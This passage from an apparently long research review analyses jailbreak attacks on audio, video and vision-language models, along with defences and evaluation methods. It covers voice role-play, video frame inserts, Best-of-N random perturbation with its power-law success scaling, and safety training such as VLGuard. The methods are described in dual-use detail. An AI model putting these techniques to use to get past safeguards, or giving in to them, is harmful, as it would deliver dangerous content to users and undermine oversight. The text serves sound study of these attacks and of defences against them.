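| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt | Seconds per request |
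|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Text jailbreak, spoken | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Search over voices | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 | 74.8 |
| Search over recording effects | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 | 58.5 |
| *Benign requests refused* | *17.1* | *30.7* | *46.1* | |

The search over voices had the highest success rate, 45.8%, but it had 20 tries and varied the language as well as accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. That rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of accent or emotion alone. Role-play succeeded more than a third of the time with a single try and took about a sixth as long, which makes it the more practical threat.

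VoiceShield almost eliminated spoken text jailbreaks, whose wording is openly manipulative, but hardly affected the attack that searches over voices. The defensive prompt worked better against most attacks, but it made the model refuse nearly half of the benign requests. Delay was a smaller concern, since VoiceShield added 0.14 seconds and saved time on the requests it blocked, which the main model did not have to answer.

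Success rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Voxtral-Small-24B complied with 86% of the role-play requests and Audio Flamingo 3 with only 5%. But Audio Flamingo 3 answered 22% of plain spoken requests, and the search over recording effects succeeded against it 62% of the time. Every attack had a low success rate against MOSS-Audio-4B, partly because the model also refused 56% of benign requests. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could easily pick the wrong model as the safest.

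Feng and colleagues did not test commercial products, loudspeaker playback or defences that alter the sound or the model's internal vectors, though their review describes several such defences. ALMGuard adapts the attackers' method for defence by adding a computed pattern to selected frequency bands of the input, where it activates the model's safety features and barely affects the meaning. SPIRIT finds the neurons most sensitive to adversarial input and replaces or silences their activity. Other researchers have trained a model on computed audio attacks, which takes a lot of computing power but adds no extra step when the model is used.

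### Persuasion or unfamiliar sound

Yu and colleagues conclude that models respond to an authoritative or friendly voice much as people do. A simpler explanation is that an unusual delivery makes the input less like the speech on which the model learned to refuse. If so, any sufficiently odd voice should have a similar effect, even if it isn't persuasive.

Several results support the simpler explanation. On GPT-4o Realtime, averaged over three sets of requests, the five styles succeeded between 53.6% and 56.7% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the neutral voice, so commanding and friendly voices had nearly the same effect. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, three of the five styles did slightly worse than the neutral voice. Changes with no social meaning can also weaken refusals, as random noise did on SpeechGPT. The search over recording effects weakened them too, although part of its gain comes from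 repeated tries.

Distance from ordinary speech doesn't easily explain why moderate emotion is more effective than strong emotion, which should be further from ordinary speech. But strong emotion may also make the words harder to recognise, and a model that misunderstands a request can't give a useful harmful answer.

To test whether a voice's persuasiveness affects compliance or only its unfamiliarity does, a researcher could record the same requests in many voices. The model should refuse these requests only some of the time, so that compliance could either rise or fall. Some voices would be persuasive, and others would be equally unusual but not persuasive, such as a sing-song voice or one with scrambled pitch. Listeners would rate how persuasive each recording sounds, and the researcher would use the encoder's vectors to measure how far each recording is from ordinary speech. After discarding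 recordings that the model can't transcribe correctly, the researcher could compare voices that are equally far from ordinary speech. Among these, compliance should rise with the listeners' ratings if persuasion matters, but not if only unfamiliarity does.

A guilty or threatening voice would better test whether models respond to social cues or merely handle unfamiliar speech badly. It is as unusual as a commanding or friendly voice, but it ought to make a listener more suspicious. Models should therefore refuse more often than they do with a neutral voice if they respond to social cues, and less often if the speech is merely unfamiliar to them.

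## Attacks through video

A video can carry most of the attacks described so far, because its frames can hold writing or computed patterns and its soundtrack can hold speech. Unlike a set of photographs, it can also convey meaning through motion, sound and the order of its frames. The same frames can show somebody putting a wallet into a bag or taking it out, depending on their order, and the soundtrack can supply words that the pictures leave out. An attacker can also extend the compositional attack by spreading a request over several moments of one clip, so that no single moment contains all of it.

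How much of this reaches a model depends first on how many frames it receives.

### A two-minute clip in 16 frames

A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. If a model reads 16 of them, evenly spaced from the first to the last, the sampled frames are 8 seconds apart. A four-second insert can fall between two sampled frames, in which case the model receives none of it. If the insert is placed at random, the chance of this is about one in two. An insert of 8 seconds or more always contains a sampled frame. If the model still reads only 16 frames, the gaps grow to 40 seconds in a ten-minute video and four minutes in an hour-long one. A model that reads one frame a second, as Qwen3.5-Omni can, would get about 120 frames from the two-minute video and could miss only inserts shorter than a second.

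An attacker who knew which 16 frames the model processes could replace only those, which make up 0.4% of the video. The model would then receive none of the original, while a person would see an ordinary video with a few flickers.

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether five open models notice harmful footage in videos. The attacker they consider wants to get such footage past an AI moderator or summariser, rather than get a forbidden answer from the model. They added violence, crime or pornography to 200 ordinary videos in three ways, then asked each model whether the video contained that kind of material. On average, the models answered no 97% of the time when the footage replaced four seconds at a random point, 87% when it played in a corner at a fifth of the frame's height and width, and 89% when it was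 laid half-transparent over every frame.

The researchers attribute much of the first result to sparse sampling, but that alone can't explain a figure as high as 97%. A 16-frame model should catch about half of the four-second inserts in a two-minute video, by the arithmetic above, and more in a shorter one. The overlay appears in every frame, so sampling can't cause a model to miss it. Cao and colleagues point to two further causes. Many models merge neighbouring vectors to save tokens, for example by shrinking a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, which blurs small details. Language models may also give too little weight to the encoder's output. In LLaVA-Video, the encoder's own vectors identified harmful videos more reliably than the full model's answers did.

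Models sometimes answered yes without recognising the insert. When asked for the time of a theft in a video lasting less than two minutes, one model said it happened 59 minutes in.

### Changing only some of the frames

An attacker with a model's weights can compute changes to video frames just as to a single picture. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FMM-Attack*, did this to Video-ChatGPT, an early open model. They wanted wrong answers rather than forbidden ones, so their search pushes the model's internal vectors away from the original instead of towards a target:

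minimise λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖₂ − λ₂ D_video − λ₃ D_language

Here δᵢ is the change to frame i. D_video measures how far the encoder's vectors move from those of the unaltered video, D_language does the same for the language model's last hidden layer, and the λs set the relative weights. The first term sums the sizes of the changes to each frame, which favours leaving some frames unaltered. The attack also changes only the frames with the most motion, on the theory that these carry the most information.

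Altering a few frames can be enough to change the model's answer because the answer depends on all the frames together. If the model averages the vectors of N frames, and the attacker shifts K of them by a distance d in the same direction, the average shifts by (K/N) · d. Changing one frame in five therefore shifts the average a fifth as far as changing every frame, which may still be enough if d is large. The formula doesn't hold exactly for a model that passes every frame's vectors to the language model, but that model's answer still depends on all of them.

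The results show the same decline. GPT-3.5 rated how well Video-ChatGPT's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of frames changed | Frames with most motion | Random frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 20% | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| 40% | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| 60% | 2.22 | 2.24 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| All | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Changing a fifth of the frames made the answers worse, but by less than a third as much as changing them all. Choosing frames by their motion made almost no difference. With every frame altered, the model did worse than it did with a completely black video (2.50), and some of its answers turned into repeated numbers. The attack could make a video summary worse, but the experiment didn't test whether it could also make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

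Few researchers had followed this up by mid-2025. Wen and colleagues listed 25 adversarial attacks in their survey, most of them on speech. Only FMM-Attack and one other targeted language models that take video.

### Spreading a request over time

*TempJail* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) spreads a request's meaning over a five-second clip as on-screen text and uses software to search for a timing that works. Across 100 requests from two test sets, the success rate on GPT-5 rose from 11% with evenly timed text to 71% with the best timing found. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from 81% to 92%.

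Part of the rise on GPT-5 may come from repeated attempts rather than better timing. The search could try up to 30 timings per request, while the evenly timed version had only one. If each timing had an independent 11% chance of working, at least one of 30 would work 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests probably fail whatever the timing, but the researchers didn't compare their search with 30 random timings. They also counted a request as successful if any of five answers was harmful.

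A smaller test with fixed text is more direct. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of three random timings raised success from 52% to 68%, or eight more requests out of 50. This may simply be because the timing also determines how many frames show each piece of text, since the model received ten frames per second in this test.

The moving images contributed little to the attack. On GPT-5, text on a plain white background succeeded 78% of the time, slightly more often than text over generated footage. This is a typographic attack with text timed to appear during the video, and it provides little evidence about the effect of motion. A different paper with the same name, *TempJail* (2026), concerns video generators, where unsafe content can emerge from consecutive frames.

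### Video compared with stills

In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Wang, He and colleagues argue that video jailbreaks work better than image jailbreaks and hold up better against protective system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation.

They tested three open models (VideoLLaMA2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) with 2,000 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 160 of those requests. As a control, they presented six kinds of picture, each first as a single image and then as a video repeating that image over four frames. A guard model judged the answers. The table gives the average success rate across the five models, in per cent.

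| Picture | Single image | Repeated over four frames |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless picture, request typed | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Illustration of the key phrase | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Key phrase in writing | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Illustration and writing | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| Qi and colleagues' computed image | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| FigStep | 25.9 | 28.6 |

Repetition helped in three cases and hurt in three, with an average change of 0.1 percentage points. FigStep supports the claim best, because its rate rose on all five models. The largest rise was on GPT-4.1-nano, from 22.5% to 28.1%, or nine more requests out of 160.

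The researchers' own attack did better, at 36.4%. It shows four differently worded versions of the request, one per frame, chosen to resemble pictures of harmless questions. But the researchers never gave a model those four frames as separate stills, a comparison needed to support the claim. The typed instruction also differed from FigStep's. The extra success could therefore come from the video format, the use of four wordings instead of one, or the instruction.

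Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals learned on images apply less strongly when a model treats its input as a video. When they asked two Qwen models whether an input was an image or a video, the models were more likely to answer "video" for four different frames than for four identical ones. The explanation is plausible, but four different wordings might also have weakened refusals if shown as separate images.

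The claim about protective prompts has weaker support. A prompt designed against FigStep reduced that attack's success from 24.3% to 8.1% with a single image and from 25.0% to 5.6% with the image repeated as a video, so the video version withstood the prompt slightly less well. Only the attack with four wordings stayed nearly as successful, falling from 38.8% to 35.6%. A new prompt that demanded strict scrutiny of video reduced that attack's success to 26.3% and the success of the other two to almost nothing. The researchers don't say which model they used for this test, and they didn't measure how many harmless requests the new prompt would block.

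Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, came closer to separating the effects of format, motion and variety. They generated four two-second clips for each of 1,460 harmful requests and showed eight open models one to four of the clips. When the request was typed, the average attack success rate rose from 56.7% with one clip to 64.6% with four. The gain was 18 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and nearly zero on LLaVA-Video-7B. When the request was written inside the video, the average rose only from 67.2% to 70.3%.

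They then compared the videos containing the written request with less varied versions. These are the success rates in the four-clip setting, in per cent:

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Image frame | 50.5 | 58.0 |
| Static video | 67.5 | 72.7 |
| One clip repeated | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| Four different clips | 80.3 | 73.2 |

Static video was more effective than images by about 15 percentage points or more on both models, which suggests that the video format itself has an effect, though this effect was mostly absent with Wang and colleagues' repeated stills. Motion and variety added another 13 points on the first model but less than one on the second. On Qwen3-VL-8B, repeating one clip was less effective than using an image, so not every video is more dangerous than an image.

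### Harmful pairs of video and text

An attack can work without timing tricks if the video shows what the text leaves out. For *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built 1,132 ten-second videos and paired each with two questions. One states the harmful purpose openly, and the other sounds harmless because it refers only to something "shown in the video". Across 24 models, all now old, the open version succeeded 39.1% of the time and the harmless-sounding one 67.2%. The rates were 14.8% and 43.3% on GPT-4o, and 7.9% and 23.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

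The scoring was more careful than usual. A judge model gave probabilities to the ratings 1 to 5, and the researchers took the weighted average:

score = Σ k · p(k), for k from 1 to 5

If the judge gives an answer a 60% chance of being a 2 and a 40% chance of being a 4, the answer scores 2.8, just below the threshold of 2.85. The researchers chose this threshold because it best matched human labels. With it, the judge agreed with people on 91% of 1,132 answers.

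The overall rates still mix serious and mild failures. Specialised advice makes up 8.5% of the questions, and models often answer them as ordinary questions. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this category accounts for well over half of the successful attacks that use openly harmful questions.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of frames. With harmless-sounding questions, the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 66.9% with one frame to 77.2% with 64, so a single frame achieved most of the effect. The rise may not be due to motion or frame order, since extra frames also show more views of the subject. The increase was larger on LLaVA-Video-72B, where openly harmful questions succeeded 52.0% of the time with one frame and 72.0% with 64.

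Newer benchmarks are meant to show where the failure arises. *V-DEAL* (2026) draws 5,020 videos from Video-SafetyBench and two other collections, and compares six open models' answers to harmful and harmless-sounding questions with and without the video. Its premise is that a model's understanding of a video may fail to trigger a refusal. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) tests understanding alone, using real harmful videos, some of which require outside knowledge to understand. A model could do well on that test and still help with a harmful request. *SafeVid* (2025) provides video safety examples for training and 2,760 test questions, half of them written to be especially hard.

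There is less evidence on recent closed models. Kang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more vulnerable as the number of clips grew, and Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 requests each. Neither team's attack used the soundtrack, where a speaker could name a purpose while the picture shows only an object. A filter that checks only frames and on-screen text would miss the connection.

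## Repeated attempts with random changes

Several attacks described so far, including *TempJail* and Feng and colleagues' audio searches, involved trying each request more than once. Most models generate text partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. An answer is as useful to the attacker after 500 refusals as it is on the first try.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that can be used with text, images and audio. Software makes a random surface change to a harmful request, sends it to the model and has a judge model grade the answer. It repeats this until the judge classifies an answer as harmful or it has made N attempts. Typed requests get scrambled letters and random capitals. Requests in images vary in font, colour and position, and recordings vary in speed, pitch, volume and background sound. A person can still understand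 the request each time. The attack needs no gradients and doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later changes.

The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Text, 100 attempts | Text, 7,200 | Images, 7,200 | Speech, 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 87 | 56 | 71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 94 | 67 | not tested |
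| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 77 | 33 | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 92 | 88 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 61 | 46 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 48 | 25 | 59 |

A single unaltered text request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Images worked less well than text on every model, while speech worked better than text on both Gemini models. The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

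### What the changes add to plain repetition

An attacker could also resend the request unchanged and rely on the model's randomness. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N attempts differ, which requires randomness in the input, the model or its defences.

Hughes and colleagues compared randomly changed requests with unchanged ones over 500 attempts. On three models given typed requests, the changed versions succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often. Those ratios imply that repetition alone had a success rate of about 3% to 19%. For spoken requests, the changes tripled the success rate on GPT-4o and raised it almost fivefold on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a harmful answer to an unchanged image.

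The researchers also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks the likeliest word, and repeating an unchanged typed request barely helped except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Changed requests still worked, and compared with temperature 1, their success rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower on Claude 3 Opus but 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

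Plain repetition can be more effective on other models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested models run through Ollama, a program for running open models. By an informal manual count, repeating a request unchanged eventually succeeded in about 42% of cases.

A randomly changed input that produces a harmful answer once usually fails when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent successful inputs another 100 times each at temperature 1 and got harmful answers about 30% of the time with text, 25% with images and 15% with audio. These rates are still far higher than the success rate of a new random version of a difficult request. Some versions therefore make a harmful answer much more likely, but the attacker can't tell in advance which ones. The researchers found no link between the content of a request and the changes that worked on it.

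### A power law from requests of unequal difficulty

Success rose with the number of attempts in a regular way, which Hughes and colleagues fitted with the formula

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for a given model and type of input. This is a power law, and on a chart with logarithmic axes it is a straight line. When success is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so b measures how fast that share shrinks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on text show how well the formula can fit. Success was 41.2% after 100 attempts and 78.0% after 10,000. A curve through those two points has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, and it gives 62.5% for 1,000 attempts. The measured rate was 62.7%.

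Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why this power law is surprising. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. In Hughes and colleagues' data, individual requests did follow the exponential curve, and only the average over all requests followed the power law.

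The explanation lies in how much p varies between requests. If f(p) describes how common each value of p is, the average share of requests still unanswered after N attempts is

F(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When N is large, only requests with a very small p contribute to this average, and for them (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Suppose that f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) near zero, where C is a constant. Substituting u = Np then gives

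F(N) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Because −log(1 − F) is nearly equal to F when F is small, this is the fitted law, with a = C · Γ(b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if f(p) has this shape near zero.

The requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 mainly breaks requests with p between 1/1,000 and 1/100. If some harder requests always remain, the average success rate rises slowly, even though for any single request the chance that every attempt fails drops quickly.

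Two invented sets of requests show the difference. In the mixed set, p follows a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, so it is near 0 for many requests and near 1 for many others. In the uniform set, p is 0.01 for every request.

| Attempts | Mixed set, still unanswered (%) | Uniform set, still unanswered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 99 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | practically 0 |

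Single attempts succeed far more often on the mixed set, at a rate of one half. After 1,000 attempts, though, the mixed set has over 400 times as many unanswered requests as the uniform set. For the mixed set, b is 0.5, so an attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to cut the number of unanswered requests by 90%.

Far fewer requests count as successful if the same attack must work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures this by averaging p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. In the mixed set, 94.4% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, but only 5.6% succeed all 100 times.

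Real requests differ in difficulty, and their order of difficulty is similar across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked them by the number of attempts needed, the rank correlations between most pairs of models were 0.6 to 0.8. Llama 3 8B is an exception to the power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request succeeded on that model within the permitted attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests, and failures fell faster than a power law.

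The constant b therefore depends on the attack, the judge and the choice of test requests, as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks of varied difficulty, and that researchers take more interest in results that follow a neat law.

### Forecasts from few attempts

If the law holds, a developer can run a few hundred attempts and estimate how often an attacker would succeed with thousands. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the attack success rates at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound. The predictions were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

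Schaeffer and colleagues recommend first estimating the distribution of p, then calculating the curve from it. Their method also uses the number of requests that never succeeded, since these must have a small p even if it can't be measured. On artificial data with a known b, its relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line.

A different Feng from the one who led the audio comparison has tested a similar approach on real models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which they estimate from n attempts per request. Their method, SABER, then extends the measured failure rate F(n) to a larger number of attempts:

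F(N) ≈ F(n) · (n / N)^α

SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, for twelve combinations of text attack, model and judge. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that takes each request's measured success rate at face value. With random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model than any in Hughes and colleagues' study, the true rate was 92.6%. SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

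In the same data, the number of attempts can decide which attack looks more dangerous. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests, beat random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they led 92.6% to 75.2%.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that b is not fixed. He measured it on small open models and found that it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He proposes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests would then be rarer than a power law requires, so a forecast with a fixed b would underestimate the attacker, as Hughes and colleagues' forecasts often did. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually turns into an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests, because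 once only the hardest one is left, the average follows that request's own exponential curve.

Biroli predicted the share of requests that would still not have succeeded after 10,000 attempts on two Qwen2.5 models. Beyond the range of the data he fitted, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution. This supports his description of p, but the method is an inefficient way to forecast, because his fit used 300 answers to each of 100 versions of every request, three times as many answers as the run he was predicting. Most of his tests added noise to the model's internal input vectors, which a user of a closed model can't do, although he found the same structure when he changed letters instead.

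### False alarms, account limits and hopeless requests

Every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000. With 10,000 attempts per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost every request.

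Actual judges can be much worse than that. In Biroli's tests, one judge model flagged 4.4% of answers and another flagged 0.3% of the same set. When people audited a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar problem with unchanged requests, which had an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases and 50% under a stricter judge.

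This objection applies less to Hughes and colleagues' results, because they filtered out common kinds of false alarm, such as very short answers, and read every answer that the judge flagged. Their procedure may even have made the final rates too low. The software stopped working on a request after the first flagged answer, so if a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure even if it had attempts left. SABER predicts an automatic judge's results, so its forecasts include that judge's mistakes.

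A company can also limit how many requests an account sends, or close an account that keeps sending scrambled versions of the same forbidden question. Hughes and colleagues didn't measure how long an ordinary account would last. Anthropic gave them computing credits, and OpenAI staff gave them access to the company's voice interface. Their estimated costs were low, at about $9 for a run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o and $866 for 10,000, including the judge.

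A limit on attempts would have to be strict to stop most of these jailbreaks. On the GPT and Claude models, between 53% and 71% of the text jailbreaks found within 10,000 attempts came in the first 100. Adding the text of another jailbreak before the request reduces the number of attempts needed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 218 attempts with the added text worked as well as 6,000 without it. An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts, and nobody can impose a limit on a model that the attacker runs on their own computer. Limits probably still make closed models harder to attack, particularly for the hardest requests, but it isn't possible to tell from these experiments by how much.

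For some requests, p may also be zero, perhaps because the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocks every version. If a tenth of the requests are like this, the success rate can never exceed 90%, however many attempts the attacker makes. The form of the fitted law excludes any such limit, because N^(−b) shrinks towards zero for any positive b. Hughes and colleagues' remark that the method may eventually jailbreak any request therefore depends on the choice of formula as much as on the data.

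No finite number of failures can show whether p is zero or just very small. After 100 failures in a row, p could still be as high as 3%, and after 10,000 it could be as high as 0.03%. Hughes and colleagues originally forecast success rates by assuming that requests that hadn't yet succeeded never would. Giving those requests a small chance of success instead reduced the forecast error on text from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With images, the same correction overestimated success by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the image requests that had failed in the first 1,000 attempts must therefore have had a far smaller chance of success than the correction assumed, and some may have had none.

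## Why refusals learned from text fail on images and sound, and training that repairs them

Much research on multimodal jailbreaks rests on the claim that a model may refuse a typed request but grant the same request in another form. For example, the cipher that Azulay and colleagues tried on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked far better in drawn symbols than in invented words. A comparison like this is fair only if both versions ask for the same thing, the attacker gets equally many attempts with each, and the model can read both. The refusal gap is then

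gap = share of requests granted in the other form − share granted as typed text

The gap varies between models and can be negative. Llama 4 Scout gave harmful answers to English requests less often when they came as pictures than as text. With ordinary speech, the gap may be close to zero. On GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Yu and colleagues' jailbreak story worked about as often in a neutral voice as when typed. That may be because speech contains the same words in the same order as its transcript, whereas a photograph can imply a request without any words.

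Where a gap does exist, there are four main explanations for it, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Safety examples are nearly all text | Safety training with pictures closes the gap, and more text doesn't |
| Image vectors lie apart from text vectors and don't trigger refusal | The model recognises the danger but doesn't refuse, and a written caption restores the refusal |
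| Visual fine-tuning erodes refusals | Typed requests succeed more often too, and a VLM whose language model kept its original weights has no gap |
| The model misreads the picture | The gap disappears among requests that the model reads correctly |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A lack of pictures in the safety data could be why image vectors fail to trigger refusal.

### Erosion of typed refusals

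*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared VLMs with the language models they were built from, using only typed requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered. The last two columns come from XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Model | Harmful requests | Same, with an order to begin by agreeing | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
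|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 | 74.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, built on Vicuna | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.00 | 68.40 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on LLaMA-2-Chat | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.50 | 88.80 |

Visual fine-tuning made the models less likely to refuse harmful typed requests. It also made them answer more of the harmless questions, so they refused less partly because they became more likely to answer any question.

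Some of LLaVA's training data was harmful. A guard model flagged 247 examples, and when Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA without them, it still answered 22.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, more than twice Vicuna's rate. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, raised the rate to 31.0% with the original data but only 21.5% with the cleaned data. The researchers suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of harmful examples.

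Erosion can't explain the whole gap, because it also weakens refusals of typed requests. The gap also appears in MiniGPT-4, whose developers left the language model's weights unchanged. The version with LLaMA-2-Chat answered far more forbidden questions when they appeared in FigStep's images than when they were typed.

### The same question with a picture, a caption or neither

Misreading doesn't explain the whole gap either. Among the attempts it understood, Claude Haiku 4.5 still complied fully more often with picture ciphers than with text ciphers. A model can also identify every object in a picture correctly but miss what the picture implies about the question.

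Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, tested this kind of understanding with 2,241 pictures, each paired with a harmless-sounding question. In one pair, the question is about getting fast results with some equipment, and the picture shows drugs and syringes. For 200 of the pairs, they compared the answers given when the question came with its picture, on its own, and with a written caption. The table gives the percentage of answers that were refusals or included a safety warning.

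| Model | With picture | Question alone | With caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.0 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text only | – | 13.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text only | – | 20.5 | 33.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are safer with captions than with images, but the results for only one of the two VLMs support this. Replacing the picture with a caption gave Qwen2-VL 13 more safe answers out of 200 and InternVL 11 fewer. Qwen2-VL's high rate of safe answers with neither picture nor caption is also hard to interpret. It refused 19.5% of these harmless-sounding questions outright, perhaps because they referred to a picture it hadn't received.

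Captions made both text-only models more cautious, but Qwen2.5 still gave unsafe answers to 78% of the questions and Llama 3.1 to 66.5%. These models processed no image vectors, so much of the difficulty must come from harm that is implied rather than stated.

Researchers can look for the effect of image vectors inside a model. They first find a direction r that separates the internal vectors of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. For a typed question q, the shift caused by adding a picture x is

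shift = r · h(q, x) − r · h(q)

where h is the internal vector just before the model answers. If even a blank picture shifted harmful requests towards the harmless side, the mere presence of image vectors would be weakening refusal. If only certain pictures did so, their content would matter. Azulay and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-VL-32B compared different inputs, rather than the same question before and after adding a picture. Harmful pictures produced a weaker signal along this direction than harmful text, which fits the explanation but doesn't separate the effect of presence from that of content.

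*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) provides indirect evidence. The researchers recorded vectors from a middle layer of LLaVA for 414 harmless inputs and measured how far other inputs lay from them. FigStep inputs lay farther away than harmless inputs outside that set in 99.55% of random pairings. LLaVA's internal state therefore differs for these attacks, even though LLaVA usually answers them. But FigStep pictures also look unlike the harmless examples, and the paper warns that this kind of measure confuses unfamiliar inputs with harmful ones.

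### Safety training with pictures

Training on safety data that includes images more directly tests the idea that refusals fail on images because safety data lacks them. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first public safety training set for VLMs, from 2,000 images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless. GPT-4 with vision wrote about 3,000 instructions and answers. Each harmless image has one harmless and one harmful instruction, and each harmful image has one instruction with an answer explaining why the image is unsafe.

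A developer can mix these examples into a model's visual training or add them afterwards in a short extra round of training. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, this round took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors. Zong and colleagues compared it with a round that used an existing text-only safety set. The table gives the percentage of harmful inputs that the model answered.

| Safety data | Typed request | Harmless image, harmful instruction | Harmful image | FigStep |
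|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 |
| Text only | 0.00 | 85.13 | 56.57 | 87.00 |
| VLGuard | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

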